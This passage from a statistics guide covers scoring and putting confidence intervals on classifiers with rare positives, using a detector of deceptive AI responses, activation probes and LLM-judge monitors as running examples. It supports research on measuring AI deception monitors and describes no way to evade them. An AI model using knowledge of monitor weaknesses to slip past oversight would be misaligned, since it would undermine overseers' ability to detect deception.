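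The bias differs between classifiers, so it can change which one scores highest. Counting undefined folds as 0 lowers the score of a cautious classifier that flags nothing in some folds, which favors classifiers that raise more false alarms. Forman and Scholz suspect that this has skewed some published comparisons. Their simulation assumed that the classifier was equally good in every fold, which training on small data does not guarantee. Pooling the counts across folds is still the best default for F1.

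A correct average over folds can also look wrong to someone checking the arithmetic. Baygin and colleagues constructed five folds of 100 cases with different numbers of positives. The mean recall over the folds was 0.847 and the pooled recall was 0.840, although accuracy was 0.888 either way. A program that tests whether published scores could come from a single confusion matrix rejected the correct fold averages as impossible because it treated them as scores from one pooled test set.

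### AUROC across folds

For AUROC, Forman and Scholz advise the opposite, averaging over the folds. In a task with 38 positives, the four folds had AUROCs of 0.96, 0.91, 0.94 and 0.87, with a mean of 0.92. Merging the scores from all four folds into one ranking gave an AUROC of only 0.80.

This happens because each fold has its own classifier, and training does not ensure that the four classifiers score on the same scale. Suppose one fold's classifier gives a deceptive response 0.4 and an honest one 0.1, while another's gives 0.9 and 0.6. Both classifiers rank their own fold perfectly. In the merged list, the honest response with 0.6 outranks the deceptive one with 0.4, so one of the four deceptive-honest pairs is ranked wrongly and the AUROC is 0.75. In Forman and Scholz's task, two folds had scores on similar scales, and the scores of the other two were far out of alignment.

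F1 can be computed by adding up decisions from different classifiers, even if the classifiers score on different scales, because each has already turned its scores into decisions. Merging the scores themselves is appropriate only if the researcher also wants to test whether they are comparable across classifiers.

Merging scores across folds can give a misleading AUROC even when the scores contain no information about the cases. If one case at a time is held out from the example set, the training data contain 7 deceptive cases among 99 when the held-out case is deceptive and 8 among 99 when it is honest. A classifier that ignores the response and outputs the share of deceptive cases in its training data would score every deceptive response lower than every honest one, for a merged AUROC of 0. Reversing the sign of the scores would give an AUROC of 1. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out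 cross-validation* (2024) uses this effect to build a simple predictor that gets a perfect score on any dataset tested this way.

Averaging has drawbacks too. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) describes merged estimates as biased downwards and averaged ones as very variable on small datasets, and notes that a fold without positives has no AUROC to average. It favors holding out one positive and one negative at a time, training on the rest, and checking whether the classifier ranks the two correctly. The two scores in each pair then come from the same classifier. For the example set, this means training 736 classifiers, which is feasible for a logistic-regression probe but not for a fine-tuned language model.

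Merging is still in use. The *Reference Manual of MEDiml* (2026), for a medical-imaging package, describes combining predictions from ten test folds into a single ROC curve because the datasets are small, and calls this "known for minimizing bias". Forman and Scholz's example and the leave-pair-out experiments suggest that merging instead introduces bias unless the ten models' scores are comparable.

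These results apply to activation probes. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) trains and tests its probes by three-fold cross-validation on the test data, and calls the result an upper bound on how well the classes can be separated, not the performance of a deployed monitor. Such a study trains a different probe for each fold, so it should average the AUROCs and pool the counts. With 8 positives, four stratified folds of 2 positives each would be better than ten folds, because every fold would then have a defined AUROC.

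Unlike a probe, an LLM judge with a fixed prompt learns nothing from the labelled cases, so it does not need cross-validation, and all its scores are on one scale. Averaging AUROC over ten stratified folds would use only the 72 of 736 pairs in which both responses fall in the same fold, while one AUROC over the whole set uses all of them. If the researchers choose the prompt or its worked examples separately for each fold, the judge is in effect a different classifier each time, and the advice for probes applies.

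### Datasets and tasks

Folds are arbitrary, so a classifier's performance on a typical fold is not of interest in itself, but datasets and tasks can matter in their own right. According to *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), pooled scores describe a randomly chosen case, while averaged scores describe a randomly chosen group. In its example, which has one group of 10 cases and one of 90, the average accuracy (85.0%) is higher than the pooled accuracy (81.0%), but the average F1 (73.3%) is lower than the pooled F1 (79.6%).

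The difference can be much larger when a few groups supply most of the cases. In a scenario from Baygin and colleagues, 10 people contribute 700 recordings, and three of them supply most of these. The classifier is right on 85.7% of recordings, but its accuracy averaged across people is only 69.1%. A benchmark in which an agent attempts some scenarios far more often than others would have the same problem.

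For AUROC, the choice also changes which pairs count. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives a formula for a set made up of several groups:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-group AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-group AUROC,

where λ is the share of positive-negative pairs in which both cases come from the same group. If the example set consisted of four equal tasks with 2 deceptive responses each, λ would be 1/4. Three quarters of the pooled AUROC would then depend on comparing a deceptive response in one task with an honest response in another.

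A pooled AUROC can hide a weak detector when many of its pairs compare examples from different groups. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested whether a model's certainty could distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones, using several answers to each question. One measure of certainty had a pooled AUROC of 0.799, but for pairs of answers to the same question it was only 0.583, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. About 99% of the pairs compared answers to different questions, so the pooled figure mostly measured whether the model was more certain on easier questions.

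For this reason, *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) does not use pooled AUROC as a headline result, and it adds that pooling can reverse the order of two methods. But some users do need to rank cases from different groups. A tool that picks the best of ten answers to one question needs a high within-question AUROC, while a tool that decides which of a thousand answers to different questions a person should check can benefit from information about which questions are hard.

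Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, also argue that averaging the tasks' AUROCs suits scores that people use only within a task, while pooling suits a single score that ranks cases across tasks. They construct an example with three tasks and two detectors. Detector A separates the classes perfectly in every task, but its scores run from 4 to 5 in one task, 8 to 9 in another and 12 to 13 in the last. Detector B has an AUROC of 0.708 in every task, and its scores share one scale across tasks. A has the higher average AUROC, 1 against 0.708. When equal numbers of cases from each task are pooled, A's AUROC falls to 0.667 and B's stays at 0.708.

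Detector A would be perfect for a team that sets a separate threshold for each task. With one threshold across all tasks, it would flag every honest response in one task before any deceptive response in another. Pooled AUROC is therefore the right metric for a monitor with a single threshold or review queue, provided the mixture of test tasks resembles the mixture in deployment.

To see how often rankings reverse, Movahhedrad and colleagues reanalyzed 11,019 saved answers from the language model Stable LM 2 12B to four sets of questions. They compared 35 ways of scoring uncertainty, two at a time. In the half of the data they kept for confirmation, one method beat the other on all four sets in 239 comparisons. In 66 of these, the other method did better on some mixture of the sets. For example, scoring an answer by its overall probability beat another method on every set, and by 0.080 on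 an equal mixture, but lost to it by 0.079 on a different mixture.

These are worst cases, since the search allowed any mixture, however unlikely. Many of the reversals also depended on how the benchmark defined a correct answer. Of 62 reversals in the first half of the data, only 13 held up in the second half under all three definitions. Replacing each method's scores with ranks computed separately for each set removed all 66 reversals. A developer can do the same for a probe, but this discards any information in the raw scores about which tasks are riskier.

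### Averages that skip undefined values

Undefined values cause the same problem in averages over datasets as in averages over folds, but on a larger scale. If a paper reports each detector's mean precision over "datasets where the metric was defined", and detector A flags nothing on two difficult datasets, A's mean excludes both of them.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Mean of defined values |
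|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.90 | 0.80 | undefined | undefined | 0.85 |
| Detector B | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Detector B is more precise on both datasets that allow a comparison, but A has the higher mean because its mean leaves out the difficult datasets. On datasets 1 and 2 alone, mean precision is 0.85 for A and 0.88 for B. This comparison is fair for those two datasets but doesn't show that A flagged nothing on the other two, so the table should also give each detector's recall.

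Skipping undefined values does less harm when comparing detectors on recall or AUROC. A dataset without positives leaves both metrics undefined for every detector, so every detector's mean skips that dataset. But when a paper compares one detector across models that each produce their own responses, the means can cover different tasks. If one model deceives on only two of five tasks, its mean AUROC covers those two, while another model's may cover all five.

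Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, studied benchmarks in which some systems lack scores on some tasks, often because of cost or private data. They argue that discarding data or ignoring tasks biases comparisons. Their method instead averages each system's rank on a task over all complete rankings consistent with the known scores, then adds up these average ranks over all tasks. For example, if system 1 beats system 2 on a task and system 3 is untested, system 3 could be first, second or third, so its average rank is second.

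Giving a system a middle rank where its result is missing is reasonable when the reason it is missing has nothing to do with how good the system is. An undefined precision is different because it results from the system flagging nothing. A middle rank would then be too generous if the dataset had many positives and too harsh if it had none.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) is a good example of how to disclose what a paper leaves out. It excluded 248 of 2,055 combinations of a model pair and a task, and its published data list each exclusion with the reason. Of these, 179 had no results file, 36 had no test items shared by the two models, and 33 used a task with no right-or-wrong score. Even a short note such as "mean of 2 of 4 datasets" beside detector A's 0.85 would prevent most misreadings.

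### Averaging over classes

Two different formulas for averaging over classes are both called macro-F1. The usual one, which scikit-learn uses, is the mean of the classes' F1 scores. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) instead averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. Forman and Scholz found the same two methods in use for averaging over folds.

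For the example classifier, the two formulas give 0.820 and 0.821, so the choice hardly matters. It matters a great deal for a detector that flags every response as deceptive except one honest one. On deceptive responses, its recall is 1 and its precision is close to 0. On honest responses, its precision is 1 and its recall is close to 0. Each class therefore has a low F1, but the averages of precision and recall are both a little over 0.5.

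| | Mean of the classes' F1 scores | F1 from mean precision and mean recall |
|---|---|---|
| Example classifier | 0.820 | 0.821 |
| Flag nothing | 0.479 | 0.479 |
| Flag everything but one honest response | 0.086 | 0.522 |

The row for flagging nothing counts its undefined precision as 0. The last two rows swap ranks depending on the formula. According to *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024), Opitz and Burst proved in 2019 that the two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5. One advantage of the less common formula is that random guessing scores 1/n for n classes, whatever their sizes. With two classes, 0.522 is therefore barely better than chance, but a reader who expected the usual macro-F1 would not see this. Heidelberg University's *Macro F1 and macro F1* (2019) lists papers that use each version and recommends using the mean of the classes' F1 scores and stating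 the formula.

With more than two classes, researchers also have to choose how much weight each class gets. Baygin and colleagues constructed a three-class test with 800, 150 and 50 cases, for which the F1 scores were 0.944, 0.733 and 0.444. Macro-F1, the mean of these scores, was 0.707. Micro-F1, which pools the counts of all the classes, was 0.890. Weighted F1, which weights each class by its size, was 0.888. Of the three averages, only macro-F1 is low enough to suggest that the classifier does badly on the smallest class.

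Micro-F1 equals accuracy when every case has exactly one label, because each mistake is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another. This holds for yes/no classifiers too. The example classifier has an F1 of 0.667 for the deceptive class, a macro-F1 of 0.820, a weighted F1 of 0.948 and a micro-F1 of 0.950. A paper could report any of these as "F1", but the last two barely reflect how well the classifier catches deception.

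The choice is harder for a monitor that looks for several behaviors, where pooling usually covers only the positive class for each behavior. Suppose it catches 90 of 100 cases of a common behavior with 10 false alarms, and 1 of 5 cases of a rare one with 1 false alarm. Its F1 scores are 0.900 and 0.286. Pooling the counts gives 0.879, which hides the failure on the rare behavior, while averaging the two scores gives 0.593. If the monitor caught one more case of the rare behavior, the average would rise to 0.700 and the pooled score only to 0.885. The average makes poor performance on a rare behavior easier to see, but a single case of that behavior can change it a lot, so a paper should print the counts for each behavior beside it.

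That sensitivity also makes it harder to put error bars on averages over classes. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, simulated repeated test sets from the outputs of 19 models on 12 medical image classification tasks and checked how often a standard 95% interval contained the true score. For accuracy, about 50 cases were enough for the intervals to contain the true score about 94% of the time. Balanced accuracy, which averages recall over the classes, needed about three times as many, and macro averages of the other scores also needed more cases than micro averages. With 50 cases, the intervals for balanced accuracy failed badly for 23 combinations of model and task, 18 of which had unequal class sizes. Detectors of rare behavior may need more than 150 cases, since a test set of that size would contain only 12 positives at a prevalence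 of 8%.

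## Uncertainty with few cases

The example classifier caught 5 of 8 deceptive responses, a recall of 0.625. Its recall on another 8 could easily have been 0.5 or 0.75, so readers need an interval as well as the score. Some of the most common methods give very inaccurate intervals for samples this small, usually making the classifier look better than it is.

### Recall, precision and accuracy

Recall, precision and accuracy are proportions, and statisticians have several interval formulas for proportions. The Wald interval, the one in most textbooks, is

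p̂ ± 1.96 × √[p̂(1 − p̂)/n],

where p̂ is the observed proportion and n is its denominator. The formula estimates the variance from the observed proportion alone. If a classifier catches every positive, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the interval has no width.

The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every possible true value p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed proportion, with the standard error computed at p. The Agresti-Coull interval is a simpler version that adds two successes and two failures to the data and applies the Wald formula. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It contains every possible true value at which a result at least as low as the observed one and a result at least as high each have a probability of at least 2.5%.

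The table applies all four to the example's recall and to the precision of the stricter classifier, which flagged 3 responses, all deceptive. The last column gives the coverage for 8 positives if the true recall were 0.625.

| Method | 5 of 8 | 3 of 3 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.29 to 0.96 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 83% |
| Wilson | 0.31 to 0.86 | 0.44 to 1.00 | 94% |
| Agresti-Coull | 0.30 to 0.86 | 0.38 to 1.05 | 96% |
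| Clopper-Pearson | 0.24 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 1.00 | 97% |

The Wald interval for 5 of 8 is wider than the Wilson interval, but Wald intervals contain the true recall less often because they are always centered on the observed value. For example, if the true recall were 0.625 and the classifier caught 7 of 8 positives, the Wald interval would run from 0.65 to 1.10 and miss the true recall, while the Wilson interval would start at 0.53 and include it.

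Anglin simulated coverage for sample sizes from 10 to 250 and true proportions of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. With a true recall of 0.95 and 10 positives, the 95% Wald interval contained the true value only 40.1% of the time. This is because a classifier with a recall of 0.95 finds all 10 positives in 60% of samples, and the Wald interval then runs from 1 to 1, which excludes 0.95. With 20 positives, coverage was 66%. Even at true proportions from 0.5 to 0.7, coverage was often around 92.5% rather than 95% when the sample had fewer than 50 cases.

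The other three methods did much better. Wilson's lowest coverage was 0.89, with 11 cases and a true value of 0.95, and Agresti-Coull's never fell below 0.925. Clopper-Pearson's coverage stayed at or above 0.95 almost everywhere, but its intervals were somewhat wider. Anglin prefers Agresti-Coull because it is easy to compute, but considers all three reasonable.

A test set with only 8 positives gives imprecise estimates of recall and precision, whichever interval formula is used. The Wilson interval for the share of deceptive responses the example classifier misses runs from about one in seven to more than two in three. The interval for its precision, 5 correct flags out of 7, runs from 0.36 to 0.92 if we treat the number of flags as fixed.

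### The argument against normal approximations

The Wald interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which implies that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against relying on the theorem when a language model is tested on fewer than a few hundred cases. They avoid giving an exact cutoff because the number of cases needed depends on the test.

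One simulation covered tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. For each size, it drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of results for each accuracy, 80,000 sets in all. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval based on the normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and it did so less often with fewer questions. On a real 20-question tool-use benchmark, some of these intervals extended past 1 and others had zero width.

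A Bayesian interval is an alternative to the Wilson interval. It starts from a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and updates it on the results. After S correct answers out of N, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S), and the middle 95% of that distribution is the interval. For 5 correct out of 8, this gives 0.30 to 0.86, almost the same as the Wilson interval. In simulations, both methods had close to the intended coverage at every sample size tested.

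The simulation favors the Bayesian method because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior, which guarantees correct average coverage. When Bowyer and colleagues generated true accuracies from other distributions, such as ones where the model usually does well, the Bayesian intervals generally still matched or beat the normal-approximation intervals. Separate simulations by Anglin, which fixed the true values in advance, support the Wilson interval.

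*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reached the same conclusion for single proportions. Arawjo simulated pass rates from 0.02 to 0.98 and drew small samples from large benchmarks. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval had the best combination of width and coverage. Arawjo chose Wilson for consistency with the other methods in *evalstats*, a Python package for analyzing evaluation results.

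Bowyer and colleagues concede that normal intervals are usually adequate when their assumptions hold, but argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large samples. The choice of interval matters little for the example's accuracy, where the Wald interval (0.907 to 0.993) is close to the Wilson interval given earlier (0.888 to 0.978). It matters much more for recall, which is calculated from only 8 cases.

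### The bootstrap and its empty resamples

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the test set. In the example, a researcher draws 100 responses at random, with replacement, from the 100 in the test set, so some appear several times and others not at all. The researcher computes the score on this resample, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. This version, the percentile bootstrap, works for any score, including those with no simple formula.

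Resampling cannot produce a mistake that the classifier did not make on the original test set. If the classifier caught every positive, recall is 1 in every resample, so the interval has no width. This is why the percentile bootstrap did no better than the Wald interval in Anglin's simulations, where the bootstrap's coverage was 0.381 with 10 positives and a true recall of 0.95. When the bootstrap interval missed the true value, the whole interval was usually too high.

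When positives are rare, a bootstrap resample may contain none. If 3 of 100 responses are deceptive, the chance of this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%. Recall and AUROC are undefined on those resamples, so the confidence interval depends on how the software handles them.

| Treatment of resamples with no positives | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 1.00 to 1.00 |
| Count recall as 0 | 0.00 to 1.00 |
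| Count recall as 1 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
| Keep them as NaN | NaN, or 1.00 to 1.00 if the software skips NaN |

Suppose a test set has 100 responses, 3 of them deceptive, and the classifier detects all 3. About 4.8% of bootstrap resamples will contain no deceptive responses, which leaves recall undefined. Counting undefined recall as 0, as scikit-learn does by default, moves the lower end of the 95% interval to 0, because 4.8% is more than the 2.5% cut off at the bottom. The Wilson interval for 3 of 3 is 0.44 to 1.00, so none of the four ways of handling these resamples gives a sensible answer. Resampling the deceptive and honest responses separately guarantees 3 deceptive responses every time, but the interval would still be 1 to 1 because the classifier detected all 3. Undefined recall quickly becomes rare as positives are added, and with 8 in 100, only about one resample in 4,000 has none.

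Anglin proposes adding one success and one failure to the data before resampling, much as the Agresti-Coull interval adds two of each. A result of 3 out of 3 becomes 4 successes and 1 failure, which gives an interval of 0.40 to 1.00. In the simulations, this pseudo-count bootstrap had acceptable coverage at every sample size and true proportion. Adding two of each overcorrected, and coverage dropped as low as 0.25 for some small samples with a high true proportion. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap, a more elaborate standard method, improved coverage, but it was still too low with fewer than 50 cases at a true value of 0.9 and fewer than 75 at 0.95.

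Researchers disagree about how badly bootstrap intervals perform with few cases. Arawjo strongly advises against using them below 100 cases, having found them overconfident in almost every setting. In medical-imaging simulations, André and colleagues found the percentile bootstrap the most robust choice across settings. For accuracy on 10 cases, its median coverage was 91%, compared with almost 95% for the Wilson interval. They consider this difference meaningful only up to about 25 cases.

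These findings conflict less than they appear to. All 25 of André and colleagues' cases count towards accuracy, but only positive cases count towards recall, so at 8% prevalence a test set needs about 300 responses to include 25 that count. In their results, the coverage failures for accuracy on 50 cases all occurred on test sets with unequal class sizes, which are usual for detectors of rare behavior. André and colleagues also emphasize the typical model, while Arawjo gives more weight to the worst case.

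### Intervals for F1

F1 can be calculated from a proportion, although it is not one itself. *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (Lam, Gopal and Qian, 2023) uses the ratio J = TP/(TP + FP + FN), the share of true positives among cases that are actually positive, flagged as positive, or both. If we treat the number of such cases as fixed, J is an ordinary proportion, so any of the formulas above gives an interval for it. Applying F1 = 2J/(1 + J) to both ends of that interval gives an interval for F1.

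In the example, 10 responses are deceptive, flagged or both, and 5 of them are true positives, so J is 0.5. The Wilson interval for 5 of 10 is 0.237 to 0.763, which converts to an F1 interval of 0.38 to 0.87. Lam and colleagues call this conversion the indirect method. Their direct method applies Wilson's approach to F1 itself and requires solving a fourth-degree equation.

They tested both against the Wald and Clopper-Pearson methods, using a million simulated test sets per setting. The last column below is from their smallest test sets, which had 25 cases, half of them positive, with true precision and recall of 0.8.

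| Method | Interval for the example's F1 of 0.667 | Coverage with 25 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.39 to 0.94 | 0.905 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.32 to 0.90 | 0.976 |
| Wilson, direct | 0.32 to 0.85 | 0.949 |
| Wilson, indirect | 0.38 to 0.87 | 0.952 |

In that setting, 23% of the Wald intervals extended past 0 or 1. Coverage for both Wilson methods stayed close to 95% in every setting, but at least half of the cases were positive in all of them. F1 doesn't depend on true negatives, so the relevant sample size is the denominator of J, which averaged 15 in the smallest sets and is only 10 in the example.

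The choice of interval method matters much less with more positives. Lam and colleagues trained a language model to find suggestions in posts on a software forum and tested it on 833 posts, 87 of them suggestions. The model had 77 true positives, 44 false positives and 10 false negatives, for an F1 of 0.740. All four methods gave intervals of about 0.67 to 0.80.

Anglin's simulations are closer to the problem of rare positives, with a prevalence of 10%. They covered all 36 combinations of six true precision values and six true recall values, from 0.5 to 0.95, with test sets of 30 to 500 texts. For each combination and set size, Anglin drew 1,000 test sets and resampled each one 2,000 times. With 30 to 100 texts, or about 3 to 10 positives, the percentile bootstrap rarely reached even 90% coverage. With 100 to 300 texts, its coverage was still often below 95%. The pseudo-count version, which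 for F1 adds one case to each cell of the confusion matrix, almost always had 95% coverage.

Anglin used the bootstrap to estimate uncertainty in F1 because no formula was readily available. Lam and colleagues provide a formula that needs no resampling, but they did not test it with rare positives. A researcher with a small test set could reasonably use either method.

For their Bayesian F1 interval, Bowyer and colleagues also add one to each of the four cells. They then draw thousands of possible sets of cell probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution (the counterpart of the Beta for more than two categories), compute F1 for each, and take the middle 95%. For the example, this gives 0.35 to 0.84. In their simulations, coverage was close to the intended level for these intervals but too low for bootstrap intervals. The simulated data were half positive on average, so Anglin's results are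 better evidence for rare behavior.

The evidence for the percentile bootstrap is less encouraging for average precision. Baygin and colleagues recommend it, as they do for F1 and MCC, but André and colleagues found that the coverage of its intervals approached 95% unusually slowly when they averaged the metric over classes.

### Intervals for AUROC

In 1982, Hanley and McNeil published a formula for the standard error of the AUROC that needs only the AUROC itself, A, and the numbers of positives and negatives, n₁ and n₀:

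SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀).

Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both score above the same negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive scores above two random negatives. The formula approximates them as A/(2 − A) and 2A²/(1 + A). With an AUROC of 0.90, 8 positives and 92 negatives, Q₁ is 0.818, Q₂ is 0.853, and the standard error is 0.074. The normal 95% interval is 0.90 ± 0.145, or 0.755 to 1.045, which extends past the maximum AUROC of 1.

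The last term in the brackets accounts for 96% of the variance. Divided by n₁n₀, it is roughly (Q₂ − A²)/n₁, so adding honest responses does not reduce it. Increasing the honest responses from 92 to 920 would lower the standard error only from 0.074 to 0.073, whereas increasing the deceptive responses from 8 to 16 would lower it to 0.053.

DeLong's method uses the actual ranking of the responses instead of the approximations for Q₁ and Q₂. For each of the 8 deceptive responses, it computes the share of honest responses that score lower, and for each of the 92 honest responses, the share of deceptive responses that score higher. The variance of the AUROC is the variance of the first set of shares divided by 8, plus the variance of the second divided by 92. The method requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed, and it can also compare two classifiers tested on the same cases.

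For the example ranking, DeLong's standard error is 0.065. This estimate is uncertain because three quarters of the variation among the deceptive responses comes from the one ranked 55th. The normal interval, 0.77 to 1.03, again extends past 1. To prevent this, a researcher can compute the interval for the logit of the AUROC, log[A/(1 − A)], and convert its ends back. The resulting interval, 0.69 to 0.97, includes much weaker classifiers than the normal interval does.

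*Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) found that AUC intervals using DeLong's variance and the logit transformation had close to 95% coverage with as few as 63 cases in total. An even split of 63 cases would include about 31 positives, so this is weak evidence that the intervals are reliable with only 8. *ssROC* (2023), a paper on evaluating algorithms that identify patients with a particular condition, also recommends logit intervals, but for recall. Neither interval helps when a classifier ranks every positive above every negative, because the estimated variance is then zero.

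A Wilson interval for recall at a fixed false-positive rate, such as the one for 3 of 8, treats the threshold as given. If the researcher chose the threshold using the test set's negatives, a different sample would have given a different threshold. *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* (2024) found in simulations that Wilson intervals were too narrow and generally had low coverage because they ignore this variation. The bootstrap, which chooses a new threshold in each resample, had adequate coverage except at the low false-positive rates that most monitors need. Setting the threshold on separate data makes the Wilson interval valid.

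### Cases that are not independent

All of these formulas assume independent cases. Several texts by one author, or several attempts by an agent at one scenario, tend to be classified correctly or incorrectly together. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, which is approximately

1 + ρ(B − 1),

where B is the average number of cases per group and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 30 texts per person and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.9, so 600 texts from 20 people are worth about 154 independent ones. Gao's 602 rows from 82 agent scenarios would be worth about 144 if ρ were 0.5.

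Anglin simulated a population of 2,000 people with 60 texts each. The classifier's accuracy had a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1 across people, so the intraclass correlation ρ was about 0.1. Anglin then drew samples of 5 to 50 people, with an average of 3 or 30 texts each. With 30 texts per person, the ordinary 95% Agresti-Coull interval contained the true value only about 65% of the time.

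Using the effective sample size in the formula fixed most of the problem. A second correction, for having few people, fixed the rest. It multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96/t)², where t is the corresponding value from the t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of people minus one. With 5 people, this halves the effective sample size. With 20 people and 30 texts each, coverage was 0.930 with the first correction and 0.947 with both.

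When each person contributes several texts, the cluster bootstrap resamples whole people and keeps all their texts, while the hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the texts within each person. Anglin recommends the cluster version, with pseudo-counts, when people contribute about 3 texts each. With 20 people and 30 texts each, the cluster version's coverage was 0.917, compared with 0.947 for the hierarchical version.

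The choice of method can change the interval a lot, as it does for Baygin and colleagues' 700 recordings from ten people, where the pooled accuracy is 0.857. The Wilson interval, which treats the recordings as independent, is 0.829 to 0.881. The cluster bootstrap interval is 0.677 to 0.916, which is 4.6 times as wide, and Anglin's results suggest that even this is probably too narrow with only ten people. The classifier was right about most of a person's recordings for 7 of the 10 people, and counting people instead of recordings gives a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.348 to 0.933.

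The problem is just as large in tests of language models. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests how models reason in games, repeated trials with the same prompt and game. Its cluster-bootstrap intervals were a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals for individual models, and 7.6 times as wide for the pooled estimate. Its figures show the wider interval wherever the two differ.

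Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped questions and found that only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every size. They knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for such data. Anglin's adjusted intervals are a good candidate for one, although the simulations that tested them used only one level of correlation at each sample size.

### Comparing two classifiers on the same cases

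Most papers compare classifiers to show that one is better than another. When both are tested on the same cases, McNemar's test is a better way to do this than checking whether their separate intervals overlap, because the overlap check ignores that the cases are shared. McNemar's test uses only the cases where exactly one classifier is right, since cases that both get right or both get wrong don't help show which is better. If the two are equally good, each should be the correct one in about half of the cases the test uses.

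The example classifier missed only 3 of the 8 deceptive responses, so no other classifier could be shown to have significantly better recall on this test set. A second classifier that caught all 8 would do better on those 3 responses and worse on none. If the two classifiers had equal recall, the chance that all 3 differences favored the second one would be 1/8. This is also the p-value in the mid-p version of the test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result because the exact test is conservative. It would take 5 differences, all favoring the second classifier, to get a p-value below 0.05 (1/32, or 0.031).

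Differences in false alarms are easier to detect. The second classifier described earlier flagged 13 honest responses, compared with 2 for the first. If those 13 include the first classifier's 2, the classifiers disagree on 11 honest responses, the first is correct on all of them, and the p-value is about 0.0005. This test set can show that a classifier raises more false alarms, but not that it catches more deception.

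An interval for the difference is more informative than a p-value. The Bonett-Price interval adds one case to each of the two disagreement counts, then uses a formula based on the normal distribution. For the perfect rival's 0.375 advantage in recall, the interval is −0.10 to 0.70. Arawjo recommends this interval for paired yes/no results, together with the mid-p version of McNemar's test. Another interval was narrower on average, but its coverage fell to 0.80 in the worst case, while the Bonett-Price interval's coverage never fell below 0.90.

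Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for paired comparisons because the normal and bootstrap intervals did badly on small samples. Arawjo also found problems with the bootstrap, since no bootstrap interval for paired yes/no results reached 95% coverage even with 100 cases. But Arawjo found that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 cases, and that Bonett-Price has better worst-case coverage and runs much faster.

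F1 and average precision have no such formula, so researchers usually use a paired bootstrap. They draw one resample of responses, score both classifiers on it, record the difference, and repeat. Resampling separately for each classifier would discard the pairing and usually make the interval too wide. The paired bootstrap still has the problems described above when there are few positives. For AUROC, DeLong's method compares the two classifiers' shares response by response, so responses that are hard for both do not add noise to the difference.

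### How many cases to collect

Baygin and colleagues computed Wilson intervals for an accuracy of 0.95 at three sizes. The interval is 0.835 to 0.986 for 38 correct out of 40, 0.924 to 0.967 for 380 out of 400, and 0.943 to 0.956 for 3,800 out of 4,000. Narrowing the half-width (half the distance between the ends) to 0.02 requires 480 cases, and narrowing it to 0.01 requires 1,840.

The same numbers apply to recall, but all the cases must be positive. At 8% prevalence, getting 480 positives takes about 6,000 responses. The first row below uses Baygin and colleagues' figure, and the others use Anglin's for the Agresti-Coull interval. The last two columns show the number of positives divided by prevalence.

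| Expected recall | Half-width | Positives needed | Responses at 8% prevalence | Responses at 0.5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 480 | 6,000 | 96,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 145 | 1,800 | 29,000 |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 245 | 3,100 | 49,000 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 61 | 760 | 12,200 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 78 | 975 | 15,600 |

A team that plans for a recall of 0.95 and gets 0.80 will have a wider interval than it expected, because a worse classifier needs more positives for the same interval width. If the cases come in groups, the team should multiply the required number by the design effect. Adding groups narrows the interval more than adding cases to each group. In Anglin's example, with 400 texts, a true value of 0.90 and ρ = 0.1, the half-width is 0.043 with 10 texts per person and 0.093 with 50.

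Estimating AUROC takes fewer positives than meeting the strictest recall targets. By the Hanley-McNeil formula, an interval with a half-width of 0.05 around an AUROC of 0.90 requires about 67 deceptive and 770 honest responses. Comparing two classifiers takes more. For classifiers with AUROCs of 0.9 and 0.7, *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* reports that a study needs 446 cases to have an 80% chance that the interval for the difference lies entirely above 0.15.

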